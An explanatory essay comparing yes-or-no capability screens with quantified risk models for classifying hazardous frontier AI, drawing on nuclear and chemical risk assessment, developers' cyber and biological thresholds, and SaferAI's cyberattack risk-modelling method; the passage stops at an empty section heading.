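# Classifying hazardous AI by yes-or-no screens or by quantified risk models

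## What a screen decides and what a risk model estimates

AI developers and regulators have to decide which systems need stricter treatment, such as more testing, tighter security or limits on who may use them. They can use a screen, which sorts systems into two classes by whether they meet a fixed threshold, or a quantified risk model, which estimates how likely harm is and how large it would be. Nuclear and chemical engineers had used both for decades before the choice came up for AI.

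The choice between screens and risk models became a practical matter in May 2024, when sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The promise left open what the thresholds should measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the companies may use model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a system operates.

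### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A tank of ammonia is a hazard, and so is an AI model that can break into a company's network. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. The tank is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is far larger beside the school. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a scheme that safety engineers have used since 1981. The scheme describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

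Quantified risk assessment fills in those three parts with numbers. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) describes it as the use of probability models and statistics to quantify, or at least bound, how often losses will happen and how severe they will be. Nuclear engineers call their version probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The analyst lists the ways a system can fail, usually in classes because the individual scenarios are too many to count, then estimates a probability and a loss for each class. The result is a distribution that gives the chance of losing more than any given amount.

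Much of the work in building a risk model is estimating how one failure changes the probability of another. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If a flood that stops one pump often stops the other, so that the second fails one time in five once the first has failed, both fail together one time in 500. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that assessments made only in words generally miss such dependencies.

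Engineers also call something safety-significant when, by a stated criterion, it is important enough to safety to require special treatment. Nuclear operators sort pumps, valves and other components this way. The term means little without the criterion, which can be a simple threshold or a figure from a risk model.

AI policy has three main kinds of threshold, which differ in what somebody has to measure:

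- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training.
- A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model at which its developer must add safeguards. One example comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by an industry body of large AI developers: the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
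- A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a company or regulator judges the risk unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues offer a template, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

The quantities that are easiest to measure are the least informative about harm. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Capability tests are a better proxy. Risk estimates address harm directly, but Koessler and colleagues call them still highly unreliable for AI. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. They warn that "capability threshold" has no agreed meaning, since some practitioners use it for the ability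 alone and others include the matching safeguards. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

### Yes-or-no answers and probabilities

An assessment can output a class, such as yes or no, or a number, and either can be produced with or without estimating a probability. All four combinations are in use, so the form of the output does not show whether it came from a crude rule or a careful model.

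The AI Act's compute threshold classifies a model by whether its training used more than 10^25 operations, which requires no probability estimate. American aviation rules also sort designs into classes, but only after a probability calculation, because the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators likewise call the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

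A calculation can produce a number without using probabilities. The chemical-accident rules in *accidental releases analyzing worst case scenarios*, guidance from South Carolina's health and environmental regulator (SCDHEC), define the worst-case release from a vessel as the greatest amount that a single vessel holds. Operators may account for administrative controls, such as a rule against filling the tank completely, and for passive protection, but they do not estimate how likely the tank is to burst. In contrast, Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, used probabilities to model leaks from a small ammonia store. He calculated that a person right beside the tank would face at most a 2.7 in 100,000 chance a year of dying from a leak.

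Abrahamsson compares that last figure with a limit, noting that it lies just above what Dutch authorities tolerated for existing plants, so a full probability model can end in a yes or no. But that classification can be no more reliable than the number behind it. Abrahamsson points to a European exercise in which several teams analysed the same chemical facility and reached widely different results because they had chosen different methods, models and assumptions. Unless the analysts describe their uncertainty, he argues, comparing such results with a fixed limit is fairly arbitrary. The classification can also depend on whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to a more pessimistic point of the distribution, which rules do not always specify.

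### Six levels of treating uncertainty

There are also steps between a yes-or-no screen and a full risk model. Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996) sets out six, which Touzet and colleagues summarise for AI roughly as follows.

| Level | What the analyst produces |
|---|---|
| 0 | The identity of the hazard, with no attempt to size the risk |
| 1 | The worst case: the most damage possible to the whole population |
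| 2 | A plausible upper bound: the most damage to the groups most likely to suffer it |
| 3 | A single best estimate, such as a mean or a median |
| 4 | One risk curve, showing for each amount of damage the probability of at least that much |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far experts or data sources disagree |

Levels 1 and 2 use bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation meant to show that the true consequence or risk cannot be worse than the calculated one. Level 4 combines uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance in a single curve, while level 5 separates them. With a fair die, each face has a known probability of one in six, and only the next throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are uncertain too. At level 5, the distance between the curves represents this uncertainty about the probabilities.

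Abrahamsson's ammonia store illustrates how much the level matters. He was unsure of the wind speed, the size of the hole and how freely the gas would flow through it. When he set all of these to their worst values, the concentration at one point near the tank was 45,273 milligrams per cubic metre in one type of weather. He then gave each input a probability distribution and ran 10,000 simulations. In 95% of them the concentration stayed below 12,110 milligrams per cubic metre, so the worst case was almost four times as high. To allow for error in the leak and dispersion models, he repeated the simulation 40 times, which produced 40 curves instead of one. These curves show gas concentration rather than deaths, but an analyst builds a level 5 result in the same way.

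The highest level is not right for every decision. A full treatment of uncertainty is complex and costly, and Paté-Cornell's paper discusses when it is justified. Level 0 can be enough for a policy that tolerates no risk at all, or where precautions are cheap and the decision is clear, although Abrahamsson thought that few practical decisions in his field fit that description. Level 1 is enough if knowing the worst possible loss is sufficient to make the decision. It is a poor way to choose between two safety measures on a limited budget, because nobody can ensure that two worst-case analyses are equally pessimistic. A test of what an AI model can do, without an estimate of harm, belongs at level 0 because it identifies a hazard.

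### One attack, worked both ways

Suppose criminals use a certain kind of cyberattack, and a developer is about to release an AI model that might help them. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 200 | 300 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 24 |
| Cost of each success | $2 million | $2 million |
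| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $48 million |

Uplift is how much using the AI system increases an actor's ability to cause harm. It is measured here as expected harm and equals $28 million a year.

The $28 million increase in harm has three parts. Harm would rise by $10 million if the model drew in more attackers but the success rate stayed at 5%, and by $12 million if the success rate rose but the number of attacks stayed at 200. The remaining $6 million arises because the extra attackers also succeed at the higher rate. A developer can use this breakdown to compare safeguards, since identity checks on users would mainly hold down the number of attacks, and faster repair of software flaws would mainly hold down the success rate.

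These results are only as good as their inputs, and nobody has observed the 300 attacks or the 8%. For a new AI model, such figures would often have to come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. If the true success rate with AI were 6% rather than 8%, the uplift would be $16 million. At 10% it would be $40 million. Fourteen extra losses of $2 million each also have the same expected value as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single $2.8 billion loss, yet few governments would treat them alike. For this reason, Paté-Cornell considers the product of probability and consequence insufficient for a decision-maker who gives more weight to extremes. The total also omits any type of attack that the analyst failed to think of. According to the US National Academies, there is no valid way to quantify some important elements of risk.

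A screen of the same model is much simpler. Testers set up a practice network and record whether the model completes the attack. They can do this before release, without guessing how many criminals there are, and others can repeat the test. If the model succeeds, the testers know it has a particular dangerous ability.

They have learned nothing about the number of attacks without the model (200) or with it (300), or about the 8% success rate with it. A model that passes the test might add no harm, because criminals already have tools that work as well. A model might also fail and still add $10 million a year in harm, if it writes convincing fraudulent emails and so draws in another hundred attackers who can do the remaining steps themselves. The test result also doesn't depend on the release condition, meaning who can use the model and under what controls. If only a few vetted employees can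 use the model, the number of attacks may stay at 200 and the success rate at 5%, for an uplift of zero, but the test result would be the same.

### False clearance and false alarm

Any yes-or-no classification can produce two kinds of error. A false clearance puts a hazardous item in the class without stricter treatment, which engineers would call screening it out. A false alarm screens in an item that is not hazardous, so it gets stricter treatment unnecessarily. Compute thresholds can produce both errors, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, because a small model may have harmful capabilities and a large one may have only benign ones.

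The two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose safeguards for the model above cost $3 million a year and would prevent all $28 million of extra harm if the model is hazardous. A false alarm would then waste $3 million, while a false clearance would save that $3 million but allow $28 million of harm. The safeguards are therefore worth buying whenever the chance that the model is hazardous exceeds 3/28, or about 11%. A developer who waited until the model was more likely than not to be hazardous would wait far too long. A sensible screen for severe harms will therefore produce many false alarms. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the break-even chance would be 71%, and the same screen would produce too many false alarms to be worth using.

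A false alarm is also easier to correct than a false clearance, because it usually leads to further study, while a false clearance tends to end the inquiry. Nuclear analysts face this problem when they screen floods, storms and other external hazards to decide which ones to include in a risk model. A hazard that they wrongly leave out is missing from every later calculation, and an OECD report found that they use a wide variety of criteria for the choice. A developer has some reason to prefer a lenient test, since it bears the delay and lost sales from most false alarms, while the harm from a false clearance falls on the victims of an attack. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds work in practice.

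### Three views on how to classify AI

The Frontier Model Forum holds that, for now, AI systems should be classified by yes-or-no screens for dangerous capabilities, because testers can measure capabilities more easily than anyone can estimate risk. Touzet and colleagues favor quantified risk models. They argue that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk itself, so a test score should be one input to a model of likelihood and harm. Koessler and colleagues want developers to decide mainly by capability screens, but to set the screens' thresholds using a risk model and a stated limit on acceptable risk.

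## The case for classifying AI by yes-or-no screens

The argument for screens is that testers can measure what a model can do, but nobody can yet estimate its risk with much confidence. Screens also let developers and governments agree on a trigger before a model exists, and let outsiders check later whether the model has met it. If the possible harm is severe enough, safeguards are justified at almost any plausible probability. A developer that waits for a good estimate of that probability may release several models in the meantime.

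Most developers that publish a safety policy already use such screens. METR, a research organisation, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### Capabilities are easier to measure than risk

Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers lack both. Severe harm from AI has little history, models may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and the damage depends on how people and institutions react. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that numerical estimates of AI risk often come from experts, whereas nuclear engineers can often start from records of failed components. Even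 the baseline level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the present cost of cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

A capability test avoids most of these problems, because testers need not predict what anyone will do with the model. The advantage is smaller in biology, where testers cannot stage a real attack. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as tests of biological knowledge, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and studies that compare people working with and without it. The Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and says nobody yet knows which combination would. Evaluators must then weigh all the evidence to reach a yes or no, and two careful teams could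 reach different answers.

A preference for measurable hazards can also leave others out. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a capability as relevant to severe risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the danger be measurable. A severe hazard that nobody knows how to test for would fail that criterion.

### A trigger agreed in advance

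Once a company has trained a model, it has spent the money and a rival may be about to release something similar, which makes it a bad time to decide how much danger is too much. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to set thresholds before development, which also gives them time to prepare safeguards and gives outsiders something to hold them to. It warns that safety decisions may otherwise become ad hoc.

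The Forum's members generally use two thresholds in sequence. A model that reaches an "enabling capability threshold" gets a closer assessment and perhaps stronger safeguards. The developer then decides, by a separate standard, whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. Developers therefore don't have to build expensive protections against abilities that no model has yet. In the second stage, they can also consider how people will use a system after its release. This partly addresses the worry, which the Forum shares, that a capability threshold alone may miss such use.

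A model that does not reach the first threshold does not go on to the second stage. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind deems such a model an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company tries to avoid wrongly clearing a model by setting "alert thresholds", designed to flag it before it reaches the capability level of concern.

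Outsiders can check much less than proponents of screens suppose. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on their own private tests, so nobody else can verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but there is no common standard to hold it to. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability thresholds that developers would cross only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

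A precise number is no easier to police than a vague phrase unless someone else can repeat the measurement, and the perplexity proposal shows how hard that is to achieve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

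More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must not cross, with robust enforcement. A red line is a prohibition, whereas a developer's threshold usually triggers safeguards and lets work continue. Governments that disagree about the probability of a catastrophe might still agree on a prohibition. But some of the campaign's suggested lines, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, restrict how people use AI. Governments would have to inspect that use to enforce them, since no test of a model's abilities could reveal a violation.

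### Severe harm and the cost of waiting

The Frontier Model Forum reserves these frameworks for a narrow group of risks. The model must add to what existing tools allow, the harm must be large and possibly sudden or irreversible, and there must be a credible path to it. The Forum accepts that this path can be improbable if the harm is bad enough.

Suppose an attack would cause $30 billion in damage and safeguards costing $30 million a year would prevent it. These figures are invented, but the British government classes damage in the tens of billions of pounds as catastrophic. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of the attack exceeds one in 1,000 a year. If one expert puts that chance at 1% and another at 20%, the safeguards are worth buying on either estimate, so more research to settle the disagreement would not change the decision.

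The example still depends on judging that the chance is above one in 1,000 and not, say, one in a million. It also assumes that safeguards are cheap, but they can be expensive because many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon can help someone else develop a drug. If keeping the model from legitimate users cost $3 billion a year, the break-even chance would rise to 10%, and the two experts would make opposite decisions. When the harm is severe, a precise probability is therefore unnecessary only if safeguards are cheap compared with the harm.

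The need to prepare early strengthens the case for acting on rough judgments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protections against biological and cyber threats may take a long time to prepare, and that the most severe harms may come with little warning. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological risk from a quantified model and found too little evidence to set a number. If developers had to wait for such a number, they would have no biological threshold today. The Forum still expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable methods become available.

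### The wording of the developers' thresholds

The leading developers ask their assessors to establish different things. The table paraphrases their main thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
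| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale |
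| Anthropic, CB-1 | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No threshold | Significantly helps threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later OpenAI nevertheless applied the Critical cyber threshold for the first time, to its model Astra. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and release.

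Google DeepMind's wording dates from April 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company was still assessing models against its critical capability levels in October. The April version also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, so two yes-or-no thresholds now produce three classes. Its weapons thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues quote it. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks as a category that February.

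OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe only what a model can do. *Path to Astra* attributes Astra's classification to its ability, given the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The Anthropic thresholds and OpenAI's High level for biology describe uplift, so an assessor has to compare what people can do with and without the model, but does not need to know how many would attempt an attack. OpenAI's Critical level for biology mixes the two approaches, since a model can qualify either by helping an expert or by doing the work alone.

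Google DeepMind's thresholds describe expected harm, although the company calls them capability thresholds. Taken literally, they require an estimate of how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, and advocates of screens say nobody can measure these well. In practice, Google DeepMind tests the model on particular threat scenarios and then makes a judgment, conceding that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

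### A binary trigger for cyberattacks

To make cyber thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose a shared series. The lowest applies when a model completes a full 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. Testers must decide in advance how many trials to run and which software will connect the model to its tools. If the model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, its developer must add safeguards. Higher thresholds would cover finding and exploiting real software flaws, and unaided attacks on hardened targets.

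They prefer this to a minimum success rate, such as 5%, because anyone who chose 5% would have to defend it against 4% or 6%. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. The first two that did, in April 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had independently identified a meaningful step in capability at the same two models. A common trigger would have covered both. Instead, OpenAI introduced safeguards for GPT-5.5 under its High threshold, while Mythos Preview activated no formal protocol because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

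The "distinguishable from zero" threshold avoids less argument than it seems to, because a single success is enough to meet it. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate, to be above zero. They want to prevent one lucky trial from deciding the classification, but the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, regardless of the number of trials.

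The number of trials then acts as a success-rate threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 10 trials but only about a 5% chance of failing all of 60, so objections to a 5% threshold also apply to 60 trials. The computing budget is open to a similar objection, since success rates rise with the budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. A model that never succeeds within the limit might succeed for an attacker with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the budget as part of the threshold. Their trigger is still easier to check than a rate, because one verified completion is enough to meet it.

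### Whether the trigger needs a harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues also calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks, but they say the lowest threshold would stand even if those figures changed, because the harm model "is not a premise of the trigger". They are right about the figures, because even if their damage estimate were ten times too high, models would still have gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it.

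But a first success justifies safeguards only if the task is dangerous. Models have also started solving many harmless puzzles that they never solved before, and nobody demands safeguards for those. Even among simulated attacks, models would probably have succeeded sooner on a 10-step network and later on a 60-step one. A first success therefore doesn't explain why the line belongs at the end of this particular attack.

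A better explanation is that full completion removes the need for a skilled attacker. Every step must succeed, so a criminal whose model can do 31 of the 32 steps still needs someone who can do the remaining one. If the model can do all 32, a person with no expertise can use it. This is a good reason to set the threshold at full completion rather than halfway. But crossing that threshold calls for new safeguards only if many attackers are held back by lack of skill rather than lack of motive, if success on the practice network carries over to real ones, and if the resulting attacks would do serious damage and be hard to stop.

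The trigger therefore rests on a rough premise about harm, with no dollar figure. It requires something like level 0 on Paté-Cornell's scale, which is identifying a hazard, and a belief that the hazard could be severe. Anterola and colleagues nearly accept this when they write that the harm model explains why the transition matters.

Another argument for drawing the line at zero is that rivals may find it easier to agree on. Companies with different views of the danger may all accept "none" as a boundary even if they would disagree over 5%. That favours zero over other success rates on a given test but doesn't help anyone choose the test. It also doesn't work for every threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a set of 1,507 tasks to measure whether models can exploit real software flaws, and the best models already succeed about 20% of the time. Because models already score above zero on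 these tasks, somebody would have to choose another rate and justify it.

### "Significant" and "meaningful"

Many thresholds depend on an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". When the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biological thresholds, it found that all of them qualified uplift with a word of this kind. It concedes that this leaves developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable and makes companies hard to compare. Critics object that this lets a company decide which class its own model belongs to.

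Anterola and colleagues describe an example from April 2026. In its report on the model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that the wording of its CB-2 threshold, taken literally, would cover that model and many others, since they already gave significant help to the people concerned. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. It also found it hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set aside the threshold's plain meaning.

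Judging whether a model's help is "significant" also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. Other developers use the tools available when they run the assessment, so each new model raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each add two percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and the threshold is five points. No model crosses the threshold, yet together they raise the chance by 20 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but the Forum worries that using one could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals do not.

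Defenders of screens can reply that vague words are a fault of particular thresholds, not of screens in general. The simulated network attack replaces "meaningful" with an event that either happened or did not. Where no such test exists, a developer could publish its evidence and let outsiders classify the system, although a review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Risk models also leave room for discretion, since a developer can choose the scenarios, the experts and the level of risk it will accept. A convenient assumption among dozens of inputs may be harder for readers to notice and dispute than the word "significant" in a threshold.

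This reply works better for cyberattacks than for biology. A developer could define significant uplift as doubling the rate at which novices complete a set of laboratory tasks, and outsiders could then check the result. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not get anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials, so it wants the threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards. The developer would also have to justify choosing a doubling over a 50% increase, which would be hard without some estimate of how much harm each would cause.

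## The case for quantified risk models of AI

Advocates of risk models think capability screens are too limited because they identify dangerous abilities without estimating the harm that could result. Touzet and colleagues argue that a dangerous ability is only a source of risk. If so, the harm also depends on who uses the ability and against whom. A developer that looks only at test scores cannot tell how much harm to expect, whether its safeguards are strong enough, or which of two hazards is worse.

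A risk model can address all of these questions, but it needs numbers that nobody has measured well. Much of the disagreement is about whether a rough estimate is better than none.

### What a capability class leaves out

Suppose an AI model crosses a company's thresholds for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The cyber hazard might lead to thousands of small thefts a year, and the biological one to a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. A yes-or-no screen puts both in the same class, which doesn't help the company decide where to spend its money. To compare them, the company needs a common unit, such as deaths or dollars.

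A model's capability class also gives little guidance on how strong its safeguards should be. A safeguard that blocks 90% of misuse leaves $2.8 million of harm a year if the model would otherwise add $28 million, but $2.8 billion if it would add $28 billion. The model could be in the same class either way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers' frameworks because capability tests do not show whether safeguards match the threat.

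Separate tests can also miss abilities that are dangerous in combination, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A screen that tested each ability separately would clear a model that fell below the thresholds for writing fraudulent emails and for writing malicious code, even if the model did both well enough for one criminal to run a whole attack.

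A capability class also leaves out the setting in which people use a system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf wants AI developers to define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system should work properly, and to assess each intended use separately. She considers the risk of a general-purpose model intractable to evaluate without such limits, because the model has too many possible uses.

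This argument counts against capability screens, but it also poses a problem for risk models. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also objects to borrowing methods from hardware engineering, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Pumps break down at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of faults in its design.

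Her objection is strongest for accidents in which the AI system itself fails. When criminals misuse a system, analysts can in principle count attempts and successes, much as they count burglaries. Murray and colleagues developed their method on cyberattacks partly because these are well suited to quantification.

### From scenarios to a distribution of harm

The method of Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the harm without AI, select tests of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each part, and combine the results.

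A scenario pairs a type of attacker with a target and a method of attack. Existing lists of cyber attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The analysts discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target, and favour those that are common in past records or that AI seems likely to change.

They then estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. The chance of success breaks down further into steps. If every step must succeed, the analysts multiply the chances together. If any one of several routes is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one works. The invented cyberattack that cost $20 million a year without AI and $48 million with it might break down as follows:

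| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group a year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of then locking the victim's files | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $48 million |

Here AI raises the success rate only by helping criminals get in, so a defender would know where to concentrate. Finer detail gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier to answer, but those questions may leave out routes to success that an expert would have allowed for in answering a broad one.

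Analysts base the figures without AI on crime statistics and accounts of past attacks, and an expert in the field reviews the result. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging but is little evidence that other experts would do the same or that reviewers would catch subtler errors.

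The tests of AI ability are usually benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that many models attempt. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble a step in the scenario, is accepted by researchers, and is hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can do reliably, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group using that model would complete the step.

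The analysts ask the experts this question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and use the answers to draw a curve that converts a test result into a probability. Developers can then look up a new model's test result on the curve without consulting the experts again. This partly addresses the worry that careful estimates would arrive after a model's release.

Building the curves is slow. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss and revise their answers before the analysts combine them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question, and few people do. Murray and colleagues therefore also prompted a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and averaged the answers.

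In the last step, the analysts run many simulations, as Abrahamsson did for ammonia, drawing every input from the experts' ranges. From the resulting distribution, they can say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Each simulation produces an average, so the distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average annual harm, but not how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate the total where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately.

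### Nine cyberattack scenarios

Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by unskilled criminals to operations by nation-states. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and measured AI ability with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

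Jackson and colleagues report uplift across the types of attack, though its causes differed. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. A single capability threshold would not reveal these differences, which matter for choosing defences.

Only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, has uplift estimates from a panel of human experts. AI helped most with getting into the network and running malicious code there. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the study's probabilities for the steps of this attack and got a success rate of about 8.4%. They then varied the chance of spreading through the network from 50% to 80% and the chance of getting data out from 70% to 95%. The success rate ranged from about 5% to 12%, so moderate uncertainty about two steps can change the estimate by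 more than a factor of two.

The estimates for the other scenarios depend on simulated experts, and the evidence that these are reliable is mixed. Their estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks, as they should. When Murray and colleagues based the estimates on each of the two benchmarks in turn, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that the human groups also differed from each other, so even the standard of comparison is uncertain. They also consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate how dangerous such systems are.

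The curves also need regular replacement. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between leading models. To estimate the effect of stronger models, analysts must find a harder benchmark and consult the experts again.

### Estimates in broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose a less precise method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors review a system's abilities and knowledge, what its setting allows it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from abilities to harms, and backward from harms to the abilities that would make them possible. They then rate each harm's severity from marginal to globally catastrophic, assign its likelihood to a broad band, and combine the two into one of ten risk levels.

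Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows the misuse. If these are 90%, 10% and 1%, the product is 0.09%, or nine in 10,000. If each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, this falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and it would stay there even if the last chance were half as large. Assessors can therefore disagree a good deal about the chances and still choose the same band.

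But if the last probability is 2% rather than 1%, the product rises to 0.18% and moves up a band. Bands make errors less visible without removing them, and a small disagreement near the edge of a band still changes the class. The approach covers more hazards, because assessors search the whole range instead of modelling a few chosen attacks in depth. Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but potentially overwhelming, because it can produce too many scenarios to handle.

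### Expected harm from cyberattacks

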